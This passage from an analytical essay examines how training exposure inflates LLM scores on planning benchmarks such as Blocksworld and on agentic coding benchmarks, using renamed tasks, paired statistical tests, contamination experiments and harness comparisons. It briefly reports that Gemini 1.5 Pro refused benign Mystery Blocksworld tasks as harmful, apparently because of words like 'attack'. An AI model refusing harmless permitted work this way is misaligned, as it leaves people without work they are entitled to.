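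| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic (a lift and its passengers) | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
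| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner (fetching tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport (vehicles and packages) | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer tasks in every domain when the tasks used random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more in Transport, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 41 in Spanner. Losing the benefit of having seen similar tasks in training can't raise a score, so either chance changes these scores by several tasks or random names sometimes help.

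Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in this comparison, and companies have released stronger ones since. Later studies with changed planning tasks used older models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5-72B. It's therefore unclear how much the current leading models' scores drop when the names change.

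### How large a drop has to be

A model's score would vary somewhat from one random set of 360 tasks to another. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat the two copies as independent sets of *n* tasks. If the model solves a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of one and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the other, then

*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*].

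The denominator is the standard error of the drop. If the change had no effect, *z* would be above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 less than 5% of the time. For GPT-5, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 205/360 = 0.569 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 152/360 = 0.422. The drop of 14.7 points has a standard error of 3.7, so *z* ≈ 4.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 3.9 points has a standard error of 3.5, so *z* ≈ 1.1.

We have to compare the two drops directly to judge whether GPT-5 depends on names more than Gemini does. The fact that only GPT-5's drop is significant isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5 depends on names and Gemini doesn't. The drops differ by 10.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(3.7² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.1, so *z* ≈ 2.1. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 lost more, but much weaker than one might infer from the separate *z*-values of 4.0 and 1.1.

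These calculations throw away useful information, because the two copies contain the same tasks. A Blocksworld task with 400 blocks is hard under any names and one with five is easy, and the independent test counts all of this variation in difficulty as noise. A paired test looks only at tasks whose result changed. If the model lost *L* tasks when the names changed and gained *G*, McNemar's test gives

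*z* = (*L* − *G*) / √(*L* + *G*).

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used an exact version of this test to compare prompts. GPT-4o solved 23 of 40 tasks when they asked for the plan directly and 31 when they asked it to reason first. Nine tasks went from failure to success and one went the other way, which gives *p* = 0.02. Treating the scores as independent would give *p* ≈ 0.05. The result was no longer significant after they corrected for the 20 such comparisons in the study. With 40 tasks, only differences of at least 25 percentage points could have remained significant after the correction.

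For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *L* − *G* is 14, but the published totals don't show *L* and *G* separately. At least 22 results must have changed, because seven domains lost 18 tasks between them and Transport gained four. If exactly 22 changed, *z* is 14/√22 ≈ 3.0, and the drop is clearly real. If 50 changed, *z* is about 2.0, and if 100 did, it is 1.4. So the independent test's 1.1 doesn't show that scrambling the names had no effect on Gemini. The results for individual tasks would give the exact *z*, and Corrêa and colleagues plan to release them.

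Even in a paired test, the result depends on which new names the evaluator chooses. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block tasks under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with the usual names and between 5% and 47% with the substitutes. It did worst when the new names suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they were unrelated to one another. An evaluator who tried only one substitute set could have reported a drop as small as 49 points or as large as 91.

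### Two reasons for a drop

As before, let a model's score be *s* = *a* + *e*, the score without exposure plus what exposure added. Changing the tasks affects both parts. Let *k* be the cost of the change, meaning the points that a model with no exposure would lose, and let *e*′ be what exposure still adds on the changed copy. The new score is *s*′ = *a* − *k* + *e*′, and the drop is

*s* − *s*′ = (*e* − *e*′) + *k*.

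The evaluator wants to know *e* − *e*′, the lost benefit of exposure. But a single comparison measures only the sum of that loss and the effect of any difficulty added by the change. GPT-5's 14.7 points could be ten points of lost benefit and about five from added difficulty, or they could all come from added difficulty.

Researchers have nevertheless drawn specific conclusions from such drops. Huang and colleagues saw scores collapse on a disguised version of their Blocksworld tasks and took this as a sign of some memorisation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats similar drops in leading models as confirmation that their progress rests on world knowledge instead of symbolic search. Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks and saw the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fall from 67.5% to 40.0%. They attribute the whole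 drop to how easily the model can interpret the words.

That last conclusion doesn't follow, because the renaming also made the tasks look less like anything in the model's training data. The states, the actions and the shortest plans stayed the same, so the tasks didn't become harder to search. But a model that had memorised Blocksworld plans, including the words "unstack" and "put down", would show the same decline. Inferring memorisation from a drop fails for the same reason.

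There is good evidence that *k* can be large, partly for reasons that have little to do with planning. Valmeekam and colleagues could get no Mystery Blocksworld results from Gemini 1.5 Pro because it refused to answer on the grounds that a response would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack". Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning text on scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task whether or not it was trained on the original.

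As QwQ-32B reasoned, its internal representations of the renamed actions changed and became more alike across the different sets of names. Kharlapenko and colleagues took such representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, which raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. This suggests that part of the drop came from the time the model needed to learn what the new names meant. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't repeat it on a closed model.

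Belcamino and colleagues trained a second version of their model on the same material, but with random names that differed from task to task, and the share of valid plans fell sharply. Lack of exposure to renamed tasks can't be the main explanation, because this version was trained on them. However, names that change every time prevent a model from learning a fixed vocabulary, which makes the training itself harder.

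Giving the model a dictionary doesn't separate the two parts either. When Valmeekam and colleagues included the translation from Mystery names to ordinary ones in the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks, compared with about 35% of the originals. It may have had trouble applying the dictionary at every step, which would be an effect of the change, or its success on the originals may have depended on familiar sequences of words that it couldn't reproduce in translation. Huang and colleagues found that models that wrote PDDL for a conventional planner to solve coped well with disguised names as long as there were no constraints. Those models could evidently read the renamed rules but had trouble when they had to plan with them.

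To estimate *k*, an evaluator needs tasks that the model had no exposure to in training. A newly written domain that has stayed offline comes close. The evaluator would scramble its names in the same way as in Blocksworld and compare the two drops in score. If a model lost 15 points in Blocksworld and 5 in the new domain, about 10 of the 15 would come from losing the advantage that exposure gave. This assumes that scrambling itself lowers the score equally in both domains, which is more plausible when the tasks are of similar length and the model starts from a similar score. Corrêa and colleagues used only published domains, so an evaluator can't estimate *k* from their results.

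### Why a small drop doesn't clear a model

The drop is also small when exposure helps about as much on the changed copy as on the original, so that *e*′ is close to *e*. This can happen if the model recognises the original task. If it recognises Blocksworld under scrambled names, for example, it can use whatever it learned from practising Blocksworld, including the method of putting every block on the table first, which Gemini 3.1 Pro often used.

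In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro named four of the scrambled domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It solved a net seven fewer tasks after scrambling in those domains (97, down from 104) and also in the others (134, down from 141). If recognising a domain had preserved a large benefit from practice, the loss should have been smaller in the four it named.

However, the comparison is too small to be strong evidence. Each group has 180 tasks, and if we treat the sets as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two drops is more than 13 points in either direction. The net figure for the recognised domains also combines a loss of 11 in three of them with the gain of four in Transport. If the model also recognised the domains it didn't name, it could still have benefited from exposure in all eight.

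Training on obfuscated tasks would also reduce the drop in score. Kharlapenko and colleagues found possible evidence of such training in QwQ-32B. When the names were random strings, the model explicitly identified the task as Blocksworld, translated the names and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. They conclude that its training data probably included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. The model may instead have inferred the domain from its structure, as Gemini did, and random strings may have been a stronger hint than real words that the names were a disguise. In either case, random strings hid the domain from this model less well than misleading words did, even though they look like the most thorough disguise.

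A smaller drop in score from one generation of models to the next is therefore hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 fewer tasks on the changed copy than on the original, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 14 fewer. The newer model may be better at planning from stated rules, or it may have had more practice with scrambled ones.

### Inferring exposure from a high score

Some studies infer exposure from high scores on the original tasks, without testing a changed copy. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on tasks from five competition domains. In the elevator domain, eight of the nine solved at least 90% of the tasks, including models not specially trained to reason. Goebel and Zips suggest that the domain may therefore be well represented in the models' pretraining data.

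The elevator tasks are probably in the models' training data, since they have been public since 2000, but the scores are poor evidence for this because these tasks also had by far the shortest plans. The table gives the average length of the plans found by Fast Downward, a conventional planner, and the success rates of three models without special reasoning training.

| Domain | Average plan length | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2 Flash | Llama 405B |
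|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 10.4 | 100% | 90% | 15% |
| Blocks | 26.9 | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| Tidybot (a tidying robot) | 39.5 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Satellite | 40.0 | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 98.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The elevator domain is simple as well as short. The lift can fetch and deliver passengers one at a time in any order, and no delivery interferes with another. In Blocksworld, a misplaced block can obstruct the rest of the plan. Exposure during training also explains the scores poorly. Blocksworld is at least as widely published as the elevator domain, so if exposure were the main cause of high scores, Gemini 2 Flash should have done about as well there, but it solved only 10% of the Blocksworld tasks. Llama 405B solved only 15% of the elevator tasks, although its training data very likely included much of the same public material.

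The elevator domain is Miconic under another name, and its tasks become hard when they are large enough. Corrêa and colleagues' 45 tasks have up to 470 passengers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of them, while all three conventional planners solved all 45. To find out whether familiarity raised the scores on the small tasks, Goebel and Zips would have needed a new domain with equally short plans and equally independent goals.

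## Estimating how much related training raises a score

Even if the exposure list, the recall probes and the scores on renamed tasks all suggest that a closed model was trained on tasks like Blocksworld, the model might have scored just as well without that training. To measure *e*, the number of points that exposure added to the score, someone has to train the same model twice, with and without the related tasks, and compare the scores, which outsiders can do only with open models.

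Both versions need the same amount of other training, because unrelated training also changes scores. In one of the experiments below, fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on part of a reasoning benchmark by 7.8 points. Anyone using the original model as the baseline would have attributed those points to contamination.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half: MuSR (murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP (short Python exercises). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

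| Training material | Before training | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | True Detective, 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | True Detective, 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge, 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge, 50.1 → 49.3 |
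| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval, 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval, 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on both halves, and the gains were almost the same whether it had trained on exact copies or on duplicates with a partly different plot structure. On ZebraLogic, exact copies added 11.5 points on the half used for training and 6.5 on the other. Duplicates barely helped, and one combination of shuffling, substitution and paraphrase cut accuracy to 28%. The ZebraLogic figures are also harder to interpret because Olmo's earlier training already included about half of the benchmark. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 7.2 points, but that is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two test runs as independent.

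Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. They point out that their related benchmarks are weak controls. Olmo scores 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard for it to show any improvement. Getting better at logic puzzles might not help with the science questions in ARC-Challenge. HumanEval most closely matches its target benchmark, and its score rose by 11.7 points after training on semantic duplicates. The evidence that the gains are shallow therefore comes mainly from True Detective and ARC-Challenge, the two poorer controls.

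Olmo's gains on MuSR were larger when a better teacher model wrote the worked answers, so Olmo probably learned something about reasoning through mysteries as well as about this particular benchmark.

### What this would mean for new planning instances

Because the splits were random, the half used for training corresponds to PlanBench's published instances and the other half to new instances from the same generator. Training on exact copies of MuSR raised the model's score on the first half by 21.9 points, but an evaluator comparing the two halves would have found a gap of 0.6 points. The gap would have been 5.0 points on ZebraLogic, where training raised the first half's score by 11.5, and 14.2 points on MBPP, where the increase was 16.6.

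Planning probably resembles MuSR more than MBPP in this respect, because training on Blocksworld helped Beresnev and colleagues' model with tasks it had not trained on. If so, scores on new instances would still include most of the benefit of practice.

### A smaller dose among ordinary training data

Training only on one benchmark is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion of duplicates based on what they had found in Olmo's training data. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of a given MBPP item. They used this MBPP rate for MuSR because their search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data.

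Three base models each trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these gave way to MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 items in one half. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones by these margins, in percentage points:

| Model | Half with duplicates | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
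| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The Olmo result is the least certain. The two versions did equally well on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Four duplicates per item may also be more than it sounds, because they add up to 5% of the training examples, a large share for one benchmark. MBPP exercises are so simple that a single training example could duplicate several of them, so a whole benchmark's share of ordinary training data may be well below the rate per item times the number of items. For planning tasks, nobody outside the companies knows the rate, and a developer that runs a task generator during reinforcement learning can set it as high as it likes.

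### How many copies it takes to memorise a test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect of verbatim copies in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero.

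The team concludes that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the clean models also scored about zero on the changed problems. Models this small might be unable to learn the mathematics however many examples they see.

A hundred copies of the test set contain about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, 2% would be more than 400,000 copies, far more than a web crawl would pick up by accident. The comparison is rough, because Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

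Further training tended to weaken the effect. When contaminated models trained for longer on fresh text, they became worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems helped models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and hurt those that had trained on more. The second group learned from the new problems but lost more by forgetting the memorised solutions. A few copies of PlanBench early in a long pretraining run might therefore add very little to the final score.

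Random sampling also disrupts long memorised answers more than short ones. With 316 copies, the team raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0 to 1. The largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Length matters because every token is another chance to make an error. A model with a 99.5% chance of reproducing each token correctly would reproduce 100 tokens without error about 61% of the time, and 400 tokens about 13% of the time. At temperature 0, however, length made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

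A model can recite a four-step Blocksworld plan from memory, but not a 1,000-step plan, except perhaps at temperature 0 after very heavy exposure to it. This limit doesn't apply to a model that has learned a general method for Blocksworld, because it doesn't need to have memorised any plan.

### Exposure to answers that can't be worked out

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses a cleaner comparison, in which each task serves as its own control. In each of 2,048 tasks, the model chooses one of four values to complete a database query or a Python function. An invented registry links the task's key to the correct value, and nothing in the task reveals the link. For each combination of model and task type, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the links for half the tasks and the other on the links for the rest. Each link appeared 64 times in the training data.

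Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. It still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when he also changed the names of tables and fields.

The last result does not show that a benefit from exposure would survive obfuscation of a planning task. The renamed tasks kept the original key, so the model could still look up the value it had learned, whereas an obfuscated Blocksworld task contains no such key. The size of the effect also depends on the settings, since Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength and, for one combination, at a temperature of 1.8.

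The experiment shows that exposure can raise a score, which observational studies have trouble establishing. But it measures recall of arbitrary facts, where learning the value for one key can't help with another. Solving one Blocksworld task can teach a model how to solve the next, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much practice raises a planning score.

### Mixing test sets into late training

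In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated much larger models. Their French-English models have up to 24 billion parameters and were trained on trillions of tokens. For one series, they mixed the test sets of common benchmarks into the last stage of training, which used 100 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The gains were smaller than the team had expected. Benchmark data had to make up 16% of the training mixture before the 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary open model of similar size. At 75%, the model was still only moderately ahead of its competitors and did not reach perfect scores. Above 75%, it memorised the exact wording of the tests and failed when the format changed slightly. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mixture kept the model from memorising the tests completely.

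Training directly on test sets also raised scores on some benchmarks that were not in the mixture. With 16% benchmark data, accuracy on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, while three other held-out benchmarks changed by less than two points. The model may have learned medical facts from the exam questions in MMLU, or become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

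### From one planning domain to another

If practice in one planning domain helped in all the others, a high score in a familiar domain would be better evidence of general planning ability. The evidence on whether practice carries over is mixed, partly because the studies measure different skills.

The clearest negative result for complete plans is still that of Belcamino and colleagues. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model did well on new tasks in its ten training domains but solved none in two other domains. The failed plans mostly used correct syntax and usually respected the actions' preconditions, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The model had learned to follow the rules of a new domain to some extent, but not to plan in it. Reinforcement learning with rewards from the plan checker VAL did not help. The team notes that ten training domains may be too few for general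 planning skill to emerge.

*ACPBench* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about planning, such as whether an action is possible in a given state. Training on eight domains raised its accuracy in five others from 45% to 81% on yes-or-no questions and from 17% to 71% on questions with four options. Some of this gain came from learning the answer format, since 17% is below the 25% expected from guessing. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 50% on yes-or-no questions and 31% on four-option questions before this training.

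The same training raised PlanBench plan-generation results from 24 to 44 in Blocksworld and from 14 to 15 in Logistics, though *ACPBench* does not make clear whether these are percentages or numbers of tasks. Both domains were among the eight used for training, so this was a transfer from answering questions to writing plans within domains the model had trained on.

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a model trained to predict the next state in eight domains scored 9.2% in a ninth, compared with 4.2% for an untrained model. When the researchers trained on one domain and tested on another, the only notable transfer was from Ferry to Logistics (22.3%), which both involve moving things between places.

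Some systems use a language model to write the task for a conventional planner. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model that learns which of 21 specialised agents to call on while they prepare and repair PDDL files. After training on seven domains, its success rate in four others stayed within about eight points of its rate in familiar ones, with the largest drops in disguised domains. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) reports gains on trip-planning and calendar tasks after training on PDDL domains with feedback from a solver. Because conventional software does much of the searching in systems like these, the results are weak evidence that a language model's own planning ability carries over to new tasks.

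In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models in 13 planning domains and tested them only on new instances under the same rules. Increasing the number of different training problems from 50 to 1,600, with the same number of training steps, improved the models' ability to list all valid actions in 12 of the domains, with a gain of 18 points in Blocksworld. This supports the view that varied practice helps with new instances, but it is not evidence of transfer to new domains, which the study did not test.

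The same study found that, even within a domain, models did best when the action sequences in the test were about as long as those in training. In Blocksworld, a model trained only on sequences of six actions listed the valid actions correctly 35% of the time, averaged over sequences of two, four and six. Adding the shorter sequences to the training raised this to 77%.

### Related training without the benchmark

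The largest gain on an established planning benchmark came from training on separately generated tasks. In *PlanningBench*, which is unrelated to PlanBench, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for more than 30 kinds of practical planning task, from shift rotas to emergency response. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter open model on just 300 of these tasks, using reinforcement learning.

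Training on generated tasks raised the share of TravelPlanner requests that the model solved completely from 28.9% to 46.9%, and raised its score on ChinaTravel, a similar benchmark, from 50.9% to 58.4%. Training on a similar number of tasks written by people raised the TravelPlanner score only to 33.9%, so the effect depends on the quality of the tasks as well as their number. An early batch of about 1,000 generated tasks produced no clear gain, possibly because many of them had no single best answer.

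Routing and travel is one of the generator's six task families, so TravelPlanner wasn't entirely new to the trained model. But the training added 18 points even though a search of the 300 tasks for copies of TravelPlanner would presumably find nothing. The model also improved on tests that are not about planning, such as Collie, which asks for text that meets several constraints at once. Its Collie score rose from 38.3% to 53.2%. The model seems to have become better at keeping track of many requirements, which is part of what TravelPlanner is meant to measure.

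### Whether gains from practice count as ability

The model learned from other tasks and can now draw up itineraries that it previously got wrong, so it would be odd to call those 18 points inflation.

The score without exposure, *a*, also has no natural value, because it depends on what counts as exposure. We could remove only the published PlanBench instances from the training data, or every Blocksworld task, or everything about planning. Each broader removal would probably lower *a*, and eventually the model would no longer understand the question. On this view, only memorised answers should count against a score, because they don't help with any other task.

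The opposing argument is that people read a Blocksworld score as evidence about untested tasks, and after targeted training the score may no longer predict performance on them. Belcamino and colleagues' model could solve 90% of new Blocksworld tasks, so its score was accurate, but anyone who took it as a sign of general planning ability would have been completely wrong.

Related training gives a model ability on the tasks where its performance improves, and the experiments show that these can range from one memorised text to a broad family of tasks. A closed model's score in one domain doesn't show how wide that range is, so an evaluator who wants to claim more than skill at Blocksworld has to test the model in domains where it is unlikely to have been trained.

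### From small models to frontier models

There are several reasons not to take a figure from these experiments, such as the ten points on MuSR, and subtract it from a closed model's score.

The effect depends on the size of the model. In the tests by Godey and colleagues, the 8-billion- and 24-billion-parameter models both scored about 52% on MMLU before the contaminated stage. Afterwards, the smaller one scored 65% and the larger one 80%. This suggests larger models gain more from the same exposure, although the two may have trained on different mixtures of data. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models lost the gain from contamination more readily when they went on to train on fresh text, though the largest model in their study was thousands of times smaller than some current ones.

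A strong model also has less room to improve. If it would solve 95% of small Blocksworld tasks without related training, that training can add at most five percentage points. On a harder set where it would solve 40%, related training could add up to 60. The same amount of training can therefore inflate one of a model's scores much more than another.

Frontier companies also train in other ways. Most of the experiments above used a short round of fine-tuning at the end, often through adapters. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that this may not have the same effects as full training, and they did not study reinforcement learning on generated tasks. A large company could do such reinforcement learning on far more than the 300 tasks Zhao and colleagues used, and across many more domains. This could raise scores in familiar domains by more than the small experiments suggest, but it could also produce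 the general planning skill that a small model did not gain from training on ten domains.

Finally, some estimates come from a single training run. Belcamino and colleagues' model solved 96% of the Blocksworld tests after one pass through its training data, 50% after two and 90% after three. Stopping after the second pass would have made the benefit of training look much smaller. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so his margins of error don't include the variation between runs.

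The company that built a closed model could directly measure how much training on related tasks raised the model's score. It could return to a checkpoint saved before the last stage of training, repeat that stage with other material in place of the planning tasks, and compare the two models' benchmark scores.

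## Comparing closed models on agentic benchmarks

The company that built a closed model could run that experiment, but someone comparing models from several companies can't. They usually have only the published scores, with no measurement of how much exposure added to each. They can still work out how much exposure would produce a given gap in scores.

### How exposure can reverse a ranking

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model would solve without exposure, and *α* the share of tasks to which it had exposure. Let *u* be the share of its would-be failures on those tasks that exposure turns into successes. If the exposed tasks are about as hard as the rest, then

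score = *p* + *αu*(1 − *p*).

In the earlier notation, *p* is *a* and *αu*(1 − *p*) is *e*.

Suppose model A has *p* = 0.60, *α* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.5. It scores 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.68. Model B has *p* = 0.65 and no exposure, so it scores 0.65. A leads by three points, although B would have led by five if A had not been exposed.

A's score alone can't reveal this, because many other combinations also give 68%:

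| *p* | *α* | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0 | any value |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 |

We can turn the question around and ask how large *αu* would have to be for exposure to explain A's whole lead over an unexposed B. With *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> as the two scores, the break-even value is

(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − *s*<sub>B</sub>).

For scores of 68% and 65%, exposure would need to help A solve only about 9% of the tasks it would otherwise have failed (0.03/0.35 ≈ 0.09). For scores of 68% and 40%, it would need to help A solve about 47% of them.

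If both models have the same *α* and *u*, exposure shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. With *αu* = 0.2 for both, A scores 68% and B scores 72%, so B's lead falls from five points to four. But two models can gain different amounts from the same exposure. If *α* is 0.4 for both and *u* is 0.5 for A but only 0.2 for B, B scores 67.8%, just behind A's 68%.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) measured such a difference by giving two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 the same questions, first with only the intended sources and then with an extra source that stated the answer. The larger model's score rose from 72.0% to 83.3% and the smaller model's from 67.0% to 83.9%. The smaller model therefore gained 5.6 points more (95% interval 0.2 to 10.9), enough to close the larger model's initial 5.0-point lead. It finished 0.6 points ahead, but that is well within the margin of error,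 so it didn't clearly overtake the larger model. Exposure in training could favour the larger model instead, since larger models tend to retain more of their training text.

### Gaps that depend on the version of the tasks

The scores Corrêa and colleagues obtained with original and scrambled names also show how much a comparison between models can depend on the wording of the tasks. The table gives one model's lead over another, in tasks out of 360.

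| Comparison | Lead with original names | Lead with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 49 |
| GPT-5 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 | 28 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5 | 40 | 79 |

The five models rank in the same order with the original and the scrambled names, but the gaps between them differ. If we treat the models' results as independent, the margin of error on the gap between two models is about 26 tasks. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro is within that margin of DeepSeek-R1 and clearly behind GPT-5. With scrambled names, it is within the margin of GPT-5 and clearly ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

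The gap grew from 4 to 49 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance alone (*z* ≈ 2.5). This could mean that DeepSeek-R1 was trained more on the original wording, but its score may also have dropped more for reasons unrelated to exposure. For example, Corrêa and colleagues left each provider's default limit on output length in place, so a model with a tighter limit could have run out of tokens more often.

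The gap grew by 45 tasks, and ten of those came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher score in Spanner after the scrambling. A loss of familiar wording also can't explain that increase. Practice on scrambled tasks could also have kept Gemini's overall drop small.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists results for the same models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the company's coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 4.6 points on version 1.1 and by 21.6 on version 2.0. SWE-2 also went from 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 to 4.7 points behind it. Training SWE-2 on tasks like those in version 1.1 could produce this pattern, but so could the greater difficulty of version 2.0, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

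### Practice with the environment, tools and grader

Training can improve a model's score on an agentic benchmark even if it included neither the test tasks nor their answers. The model might have practised in the same simulated shop with different customers, and so know its database and rules. It might have used the same editing commands thousands of times. Or it might have learned what a project's tests usually check. A developer that searched its training data for test items would not detect this kind of training.

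Such practice is probably common. According to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), companies increasingly train their leading models inside coding-agent loops and reward them for planning, running and debugging code over many steps. The *harness* is the software around the model during training or testing, including its tools, prompts, memory and step limits.

Experiments on open models show that training can make a model dependent on its harness. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. Each did worse in at least one harness it had not trained in, while the base models' scores varied less. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model and its tools together. Removing those tools after training lowered scores by up to 7.7 percentage points.

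Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran two open coding models in two harnesses. In a minimal harness that the researchers had written, and that neither model could have trained in, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview had trained, the models solved 34.9% and 34.4% respectively. Devstral-2's 32-point lead almost disappeared, but DeepSWE-preview's familiarity with R2E-Gym explains little of the change, because DeepSWE-preview gained only three points there while Devstral-2 lost nearly 29. Devstral-2 evidently worked badly with R2E-Gym, and the study doesn't establish why.

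### Differences between harnesses and between runs

Published scores often come from different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

The result can depend on the choice of harness even when every model uses the same one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

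| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |
| The company's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 | −6.3 |

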